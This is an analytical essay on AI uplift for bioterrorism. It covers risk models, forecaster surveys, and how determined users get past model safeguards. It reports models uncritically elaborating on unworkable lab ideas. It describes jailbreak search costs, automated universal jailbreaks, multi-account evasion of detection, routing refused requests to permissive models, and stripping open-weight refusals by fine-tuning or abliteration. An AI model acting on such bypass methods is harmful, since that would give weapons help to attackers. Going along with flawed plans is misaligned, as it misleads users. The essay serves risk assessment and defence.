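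The claim is stronger than the reason developers gave for tightening their safeguards in 2025. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A company can truthfully say this about a model that gives no uplift if its tests aren't good enough to show that.

In Anthropic's tests, which the newspaper described in May 2026, PhD-level biologists using Mythos and Opus worked much faster than those with only the internet and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments. But every protocol contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to elaborate on unworkable ideas instead of challenging them, and one evaluator said Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure". These tests came before Fable 5,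 so they don't refute Anthropic's claim about it.

Critics have also suggested that Anthropic's tests might miss dangerous abilities. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR agrees that the model probably falls below CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold, but considers the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, which would cost a customer $50. MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

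MCNAIR's most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to review for other risks. A developer has reason to exaggerate what its model can do, because more capable models sell better, but also to understate it, because a model that crosses a threshold requires costly safeguards. Outside testing would help with both problems.

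### From uplift to expected deaths

Even a precise measurement of uplift wouldn't give the probability of an attack. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, built a model at GovAI, an AI policy research nonprofit, to connect the two. The model covers what he calls lone-wolf attacks, in which one person or a group of up to five tries to start an epidemic.

In Righetti's main scenario, a trial finds that AI enables ten more in every hundred people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that national-security judges rate as satisfactory. The web summary of the work, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the yearly probability of a lone-actor epidemic would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It puts the harm at about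 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion, per year. These figures imply:

deaths per epidemic = 10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2 million

value per death = $120 billion ÷ 10,000 = $12 million

One epidemic would therefore cost $24 trillion, far more than the $1 trillion assumed earlier when assessing verified access. At that cost, the programme with 20,000 users would be worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by less than about 1 in 700,000, rather than the earlier limit of 1 in 30,000.

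The full report uses somewhat different figures. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, with 12,000 extra deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value he takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, that comes to about $100 billion. His model multiplies six terms:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

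A is the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment. Righetti scales the number of US graduates up to the world and arrives at 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with STEM bachelor's degrees and 200 million others.

L is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Righetti puts it at 20% for the biologists, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These figures are low partly because many people would give up early. He estimates that of those who put in one month of effort, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

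O is the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. He estimated it at 65% for the biologists and 26% for the others. As a rough guide, he used records of past plots, in which lone individuals who tried to acquire a biological agent succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. He set his estimates above that rate because anyone who can make a virus is probably more capable than the average plotter.

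R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. For STEM graduates, Righetti uses 0.03 per million, or one person in 33 million. His figure is between a rate of about 0.01 per million, based on past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic weapon, and about 0.1 per million, based on attempts to assassinate US presidents. He uses 0.3 per million for the biologists and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

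E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He assumes a 40% chance that any known virus design would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%.

D is the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off. He bases his estimate of 2.5 million on natural epidemics, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

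In the AI scenario, L rises to 40% for the biologists, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for the others. R also doubles for the last two groups, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. The table shows the product of Righetti's central values up to the release of a virus.

| Group | Capable people today | Capable people with AI | Yearly chance of an attack today | Yearly chance with AI |
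|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.59% | 1.17% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.16% | 3.43% |
| Others | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.03% | 1.04% |
| Total | 97,500 | 1,131,000 | 0.77% | 5.64% |

Multiplying the totals by E (20%) gives a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15% today and 1.13% with AI, close to the results of Righetti's simulations. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today but a fifth with AI. A safeguard that stopped only novices would therefore remove most of the added risk in this scenario.

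About two-thirds of the increase comes from assuming that AI also helps biologists and people without STEM degrees, and that more people attempt attacks because they are easier. The trial in the scenario wouldn't test these assumptions. If AI only raised L for STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, the yearly risk would rise to 0.47%. That rise is about a third of the total increase.

### Why the average is higher than the headline

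Multiplying the 1.13% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 28,000 deaths a year, twice the 14,000 that Righetti reports for the AI scenario. The figures differ because his 14,000 is the median of his simulations. Making the worst simulations ten times worse would raise the average but leave the median unchanged.

Expected-value calculations use the average rather than the median. Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median. Using the average would raise the estimate of extra deaths from 12,000 to about 50,000 a year, and the estimated cost to over $400 billion.

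This larger figure is less reliable because it depends on the most extreme simulations, which have the least evidence behind them. In the studies of natural epidemics that Righetti compares, excluding events that kill more than 100 million people lowers most estimates of the average death toll from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million. Someone who distrusts such extremes could reasonably use the median instead, but that gives the worst disasters less weight than the expected-value method requires.

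Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's draft first, which may have moved their answers closer to his. Even so, the specialists' median estimate of yearly deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of 2,000 compared with the 12,000 he estimated.

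The model also leaves out the danger from larger groups and states, and from pathogens that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Righetti's second scenario adds AI that can help discover new epidemic viruses. The yearly risk rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but he assumes that such epidemics would kill 10 million people on average. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, and the increase over today is valued at a loss of about $440 billion.

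### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' answers were similar. The experts expected safeguards, combined with screening of DNA orders, to remove most of the added risk.

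The median respondent thought AI wouldn't reach that level on the test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that models had already reached it. If the experts meant their answers literally, their forecast for 2028 should have been 1.5%.

But there are reasons not to take 1.5% literally. The experts gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high test score, so the answers don't seem to reflect the size of the capability very well. A forecast that assumes a capability also doesn't isolate its effect, because respondents may have imagined that a world with such a model would have more capable AI in general and other new biotechnology.

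The institute later surveyed 77 people about Active Site's trial: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, but the groups were too small to be sure that their forecasts differed.

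The results changed the respondents' views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The researchers also asked about a hypothetical future trial. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 0.3% if AI still gave no large uplift.

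The table compares the increases in these estimates.

| Source | Assumed capability | Yearly risk without and with it | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Ten more in every hundred STEM graduates can make influenza virus, and AI helps with planning | 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Righetti | The same | 0.15%, 1.05% | 0.9 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3%, 1.5% | 1.2 |
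| Parry and colleagues | Five times as many novices complete laboratory tasks with AI | 0.3%, 0.7% | 0.4 |

The estimated increases agree to within a factor of three, but this is weaker support than it appears because Righetti used the institute's first survey to set several of his terms, and the superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in that survey. The estimates also count different events. Righetti counts epidemics that a lone attacker causes and that kill at least 10,000 people, while Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents and require 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

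More importantly, each increase applies only if AI has the assumed capability. Models have passed the test in the third row. Hong and colleagues found nothing close to the fivefold gain in the fourth row, and their interval for the difference in completion excludes a ten-point rise like the one in the first two. Their tasks didn't exactly match those in the table, though, because they used a harmless virus and a shorter period. For mid-2025 models, the added risk therefore seems more likely to be well below 0.4 percentage points than above it. The respondents expected only modest progress, predicting that 11% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2030.

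### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, so these forecasts can't be checked against past attacks. The absence of attacks doesn't narrow the forecasts much either. If the yearly risk were 0.15%, the chance of 20 years without an attack would be 97%, and at ten times that risk it would still be 74%.

Righetti accepts that some of this uncertainty may never go away, but argues that developers have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that an explicit risk model at least lets critics see which assumption they reject. A company that releases an AI model without safeguards is acting as if the risk were small, even if it refuses to estimate it.

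The shortage of data affects measurements of uplift as well as forecasts. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uplift is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain, environments vary and hands-on skill plays a role. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may reflect real learning, but people also tend to move towards the majority view.

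Many sceptics think a lack of practical skill will continue to hold back novices, however much information a model provides. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, says people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The laboratory trial supports both points. Joe Torres, one of its authors, says the models often produced plausible but wrong answers, and he thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background.

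Righetti replies that it still matters that some novices succeeded. Nine of the 153 produced a virus and completed the other core tasks in eight weeks. This is a fair point about the background risk, but five of the nine had no AI, so it doesn't show that a model adds to the danger. If many novices can already succeed with persistence and resources like YouTube, a chatbot filter would remove less risk.

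A better reply to the sceptics comes from Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who suggests that someone with an advanced biology degree might gain more from AI than a novice. Such a person could spot a wrong sequence and would already know how to grow cells. Neither trial tested this. In Righetti's model, doubling L for laboratory biologists and changing nothing else raises the yearly epidemic risk by about 0.12 percentage points. At 2 million deaths per epidemic and $12 million per death, the added risk has an expected cost of $28 billion a year.

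Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Torres says models released since the trial seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, though developers will probably have released better models by then.

Few people want to cause an epidemic, which could reduce the risk more than any technical barrier. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a contagious virus might kill their own supporters. Righetti's model already assumes that such people are extremely rare, but it is hard to distinguish one in 33 million from one in 330 million. If R were ten times lower for every group, GovAI's increase would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, and the yearly cost would fall from $120 billion to $12 billion.

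R could also be too low, because public records miss plots that police stop quietly or that people abandon. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists he interviewed believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Correcting an error of that size in R would multiply the estimated risk by 30.

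## How often determined users get past the safeguards

Safeguards on a dangerous model reduce the risk only if they stop people who try to get around them. A filter's stopping rate, r, depends on who is trying, because the same filter can stop nearly every novice but hardly any professional teams.

### What an attacker has to do

An attacker needs a way past the filters (a bypass, or jailbreak) and then needs answers to all of the project's questions before the developer notices and closes the account. For each type of attacker:

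r = 1 − (chance of getting a bypass × chance of finishing unnoticed)

If 20% of attackers get a bypass and half of those finish unnoticed, 10% get through and r is 90%.

An attacker's chance of getting a bypass depends on skill and patience, while the chance of then finishing unnoticed depends mostly on how many questions the project requires. If each question has a chance d of getting the account closed, an attacker with n questions finishes with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. When d is 1%, an attacker with 20 questions finishes 82% of the time, and one with 300 questions finishes 5% of the time.

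A bypass that works on one question may fail on the next. If it works on 75% of questions and the project needs eight answers, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting all eight without retrying. Retrying each failed question once, with the same chance of success, raises this to 60%, but every retry gives the developer another opportunity to notice the attacker.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scheme for scoring the severity of a bypass. Anthropic proposes four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skilled effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. The scheme is for cybersecurity, but the criteria apply equally well to biology. The last criterion is especially important for novices, who can copy a bypass they could never have discovered. If an expert posts a working method online, r for novices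 could fall close to zero until the developer fixes the problem.

### How long a bypass takes

Anthropic's production-grade classifiers have the best published result for a defender. Cunningham and colleagues tested them for over 1,700 hours, and no one found an attack that answered all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Earlier versions did worse. Testers found four attacks on the last-generation system that answered every question in at least half that detail, after an average of 27 hours each, and found one such attack on its first successor after 100 hours.

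If testers had a constant chance of success per hour, the true average time per success could be as low as about 580 hours (a 95% limit), even after 1,736 hours without one. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, 580 hours would cost an attacker $116,000. The best attackers might also be much faster than the average tester. Paid participants found no complete bypass of an intermediate version of the system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

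The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to bypass the biological safeguards of one leading system and over seven hours for another released six months later. Biology is among the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time needed to bypass safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

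The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to the effort developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't expect r to rise just because its models become more capable.

Two results from 2026 are less encouraging for defenders. In February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that bypassing the safeguards lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but lowered that of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tried the automated attack on 25 harmful biology prompts, and between 92% and 100% got past Anthropic's classifier,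 depending on the model.

For a team able to run such an attack, r could have been close to zero on those models. A preliminary test on a task with many steps found an average loss of ability of 40%, so the loss may be larger in long projects. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

These tests covered models up to Opus 4.6, so they don't show how hard Fable 5's broader filter is to bypass. On 30 June 2026, three weeks after launch, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

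### Why r differs between a novice and a state programme

Suppose a bypass takes an average of T hours to find, and an attacker gives up after H hours. If his chance of success is the same every hour, then:

chance of finding a bypass = 1 − e^(−H/T)

The table compares a novice who gives up after 40 hours with an expert team that can spend 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, and the table uses an assumed factor of ten.

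| Average time for an expert | Novice succeeds within 40 hours | Expert team succeeds within 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 44% | Almost 100% |
| 100 hours | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 580 hours | 0.7% | 97% |

Increasing the time an expert needs to get past the safeguards from seven hours to 100 would greatly hinder the novice but wouldn't affect the team. The team would probably succeed even if an expert needed 580 hours, and it could assign more people if it failed.

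Seven hours is a small obstacle for anyone serious about building a weapon. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had eight weeks for tasks that covered only part of what an attacker would have to do, and seven hours is about 2% of that time at 40 hours a week. An obstacle this small mostly stops people who are impulsive or only half committed. Some of them will give up at the first refusal without looking for a bypass, and they also count towards r.

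State programmes also benefit from scientists who already know most of what they need. These scientists have fewer questions, and their questions resemble those of any professional laboratory. They may not always need to bypass the safeguards. In BioSecBench-Refusal, specialists hid hazards inside ordinary-looking research tasks, and the models refused between 1% and 62% of those tasks. The UK AI Security Institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, even in subjects the developer had tried to protect.

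A state might also steal the model's weights, after which the developer's filters and account checks would no longer apply. Computer security may matter more than classifier quality against such an attacker.

A universal jailbreak is a reasonable measure for novices, who need help at almost every stage. It is less suitable for experts, who might gain a lot from a narrow bypass that gets the model to answer a few difficult questions. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and still have a low r for expert teams.

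### What account detection adds

Account monitoring can catch people the filters miss. The best public evidence on how well it works in biology is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons.

*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The safeguards therefore reduced the help the researcher got but didn't end it, a partial effect that would be lost in a simple count of attempts stopped and not stopped.

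Another case was the chikungunya grant proposal described earlier. Anthropic linked it to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The company closed the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that relayed the requests, but the operator regained access with new identities.

If the bird flu researcher sent 2,000 messages before Anthropic intervened, the implied chance of detection was about one in 2,000 per message. At that rate, someone with 200 questions would finish unnoticed 90% of the time. This is a very rough estimate from a single case, and counting attackers whom Anthropic never noticed would lower the detection rate. But the research had legitimate uses, so openly malicious questions would presumably attract attention sooner.

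Detection is much less effective against users who can open new accounts. If each question has a 0.5% chance of getting an account closed and a project needs 200 questions, an attacker with one account finishes 37% of the time. With one spare account, he finishes 74% of the time, because he keeps the answers he got before the first account was closed. Identity checks help by making spare accounts harder to get.

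The number of accounts a developer bans is a poor measure of how many attacks it prevents. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for all kinds of violations. CBS News reported that the company could not say that the scientists in the five biology cases intended harm. If none of them did, closing their accounts may not have prevented any attacks.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos. This may be because the stronger safeguards on those models worked, but Fable had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and careful users might have escaped notice.

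### The weakest comparable provider

An attacker blocked by one company's model can try another's. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to compare how hard their safeguards were to bypass. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but estimates that finding one would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

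Those prices cover five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area, so a low price can reflect a weakness in an area other than biology. In biology, expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5.

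The biology result may be too favourable, because the automated grader missed about a third of the real successes in that area. At that rate, a bypass that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify as universal. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did qualify, so the grader's errors can't have been spread evenly, but they still weaken a finding of zero universal bypasses.

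For the two strongest models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak by the same method, if one exists. The estimate assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and it excludes more expensive types of attack, which can work better against strong defences. Spending $14,000 might deter a casual attacker but would be a trivial expense for a state programme.

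Uneven defences limit what a careful developer can achieve. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a rival's stop 20%, and the two models are equally useful for biology. If attackers try both and their chances are independent, the share who fail at both is:

0.95 × 0.20 = 19%

The combined rate rises only to 19.8% if the careful company improves its rate to 99%, but to 57% if the rival improves from 20% to 60%. The rival's improvement protects the public almost 50 times as much. It may also cost little, since the necessary defences are, according to FAR.AI, publicly known and already in use at other companies.

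In the formula for a safeguard's benefit, a weak rival lowers w, the share of the added risk that only the protected model would supply. The rival fails to stop 80% of attackers, who can use its model as if it were unprotected, so w for the careful company is 20%. The careful company's r is still 95%, so r × w gives the same 19%. Lowering r as well as w would count the rival's effect twice.

The weakest provider matters less if its model is also weaker at biology. Trying several models also carries some risk for the attacker, because someone might notice each attempt, and Anthropic shares some of its findings with other companies and the authorities. But trying another model can take no effort. In the chikungunya case, according to Singh, the users reached Claude through a platform that automatically sent rejected requests to more permissive models.

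### From bypass effort to an estimate of risk

Developers can use a safety case to turn these measurements into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. For misuse, the developer identifies the types of attacker and has testers measure how long it takes to bypass the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many attackers of each type would persist for that long and finish unnoticed, and how much risk they would pose. It compares the total risk with a limit it set in advance.

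Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 follows part of this method. One of its threat models covers individuals and small groups with limited resources who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The report lists the protections against them, including classifiers, bug bounties, fixes for known bypasses, a search for widely available bypasses, and manual vetting of users who get exemptions. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Because this conclusion isn't a number, outsiders can't easily work out how much it would change if bypassing the protections took more or less time.

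As an example, suppose an unprotected model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, with 0.08 points from lone novices and 0.02 from skilled teams. This split roughly follows Righetti's AI scenario, in which laboratory biologists account for about a fifth of the risk.

Suppose also that an expert needs an average of 100 hours to find a bypass. A novice then has a 4% chance of finding one in 40 hours. If there is also a 10% chance that he can copy one from the internet, his total chance is about 14%. He has 200 questions to ask, each with a 0.5% chance of getting his account closed. The skilled team is almost certain to find a bypass. It has only 50 questions to ask, and because they look like ordinary research, each has a 0.1% chance of getting the team's account closed. In this example, neither attacker has a spare account, and a bypassed model loses none of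 its ability.

| | Lone novice | Skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a bypass | 14% | 100% |
| Chance of finishing unnoticed | 37% | 95% |
| Share who get through | 5% | 95% |
| Stopping rate (r) | 95% | 5% |
| Added yearly risk without safeguards (percentage points) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Risk that remains (percentage points) | 0.004 | 0.019 |

The safeguards remove 0.077 of the 0.1 points of risk, so the overall r is 77%. Skilled teams account for over four-fifths of the remaining 0.023 points, although they posed only a fifth of the original risk. Making the filter harder for novices to bypass would remove at most another 0.004 points.

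A developer can also use the calculation to tell when it has to act. Suppose it has set a limit of 0.03 points on the remaining risk, and testers then discover that an expert can find a bypass in seven hours instead of 100. The novice's r falls to 82%, and the remaining risk rises to about 0.033 points. The developer would have to fix the weakness or restrict the model. If it did so within two weeks, the lapse would add only about 0.0004 points to that year's risk, so a quick repair can make up for a filter that sometimes fails.

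The overall r depends heavily on who the attackers are. If skilled teams accounted for 0.08 points of the original risk and novices for 0.02, the same safeguards would stop 23% of the risk instead of 77%. Red-teaming can measure how long a bypass takes, but not how much of the risk comes from novices and how much from skilled teams.

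## What open-weight models leave for safeguards to prevent

A filter achieves little if the attacker it stops can download an equally useful model and run it unfiltered. The share of a protected model's added risk that open-weight models don't also pose (w) depends mostly on how far they trail the best closed models and how fast the danger grows as models improve.

### How far behind open-weight models are

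The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

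Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of a six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

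The evidence on biology is less precise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. This makes four to seven months a reasonable range for biology too, but a model can be good at programming and poor at virology, so a general index might overstate or understate the gap in biology.

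### How easily people can remove the safeguards

Open-weight models refuse fewer dangerous requests to begin with. Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest closed models refused nearly all of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use prompts. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b refused 37.1% and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received.

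These rates apply to the models as their developers released them, but anyone who has the weights can modify the models. One way is fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of answering dangerous requests. Another is "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. Releasing a classifier alongside the model doesn't help, since an attacker can choose not to run it. CAISI points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

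RAND's Steph Guerra, whose team found the safeguards cheap to remove, considers such tampering "within reach of many capable actors". The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports a larger test, in which researchers from the university and FAR.AI successfully tampered with all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. A novice might not need to tamper with a model, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

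An open-weight model should therefore count as unprotected in estimates of w, even if it refuses almost half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts when first downloaded.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

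OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology, using public question sets, OpenAI's own data, and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. They also had it practice searching the web, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' results on biology tests.

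The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold and other open models scored close to gpt-oss on most tests.

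If anything, their comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because they didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training. But if many developers use this method in turn, each can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6.

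Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI scores at 140.8. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is slightly higher than the 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b.

Testing has not kept up with open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Some developers do take precautions; Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did so because of the model's hacking ability, not because of biology.

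### Two ways to calculate the exclusive share

Suppose first that danger begins at one fixed level of capability, and that a model above that level is no more dangerous than one exactly at it. If open-weight models trail by L months, then:

w = 1 for the first L months after a closed model reaches the level, and 0 afterwards

A four-month lead provides full protection for four months and none after that, so w averages 33% over the first year and 11% over three years. After the fourth month, the developer would still be paying for its filters and blocking biologists, but attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

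A novice who wants to make a known virus needs a certain amount of help. Once an open-weight model can provide it, a better closed model adds little. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both describe roughly this situation.

The strict safeguards on the first models that triggered them may no longer protect the public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons. Epoch AI's capability index scores Opus 4 at 143.4. Two months later, Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology separately. But if Opus 4 was just above the dangerous level and Qwen3 was as good at biology, safeguards on Opus 4 protected the public for about two months.

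Now suppose instead that the added risk keeps growing with capability and doubles every D months. Today's best open-weight model is as dangerous as the best closed model was L months ago, so it supplies a share 2^(−L/D) of the closed model's added risk. The rest is exclusive:

w = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

With a four-month lead and risk that doubles every year, w = 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. Unlike in the fixed-level case, the protection does not end, because the closed model is always four months ahead. The table gives w for other values.

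| Lead of closed models | Risk doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 months | 37% | 21% | 11% |
| 7 months | 55% | 33% | 18% |

The best evidence that risk is growing is that the worst capabilities still seem to lie ahead. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI is advancing very fast in biology but has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, though with some uncertainty. In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year if AI can help people make known viruses to 52,000 if it can also help them discover new ones, almost two doublings. If models took two years to progress from the first capability to the second, a doubling time of one year would be about right.

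Nobody has measured that doubling time, though, and Active Site's laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about it. Novices with the best models of mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. Several years of rapid AI progress had apparently added so little risk from novices that there was not much to double.

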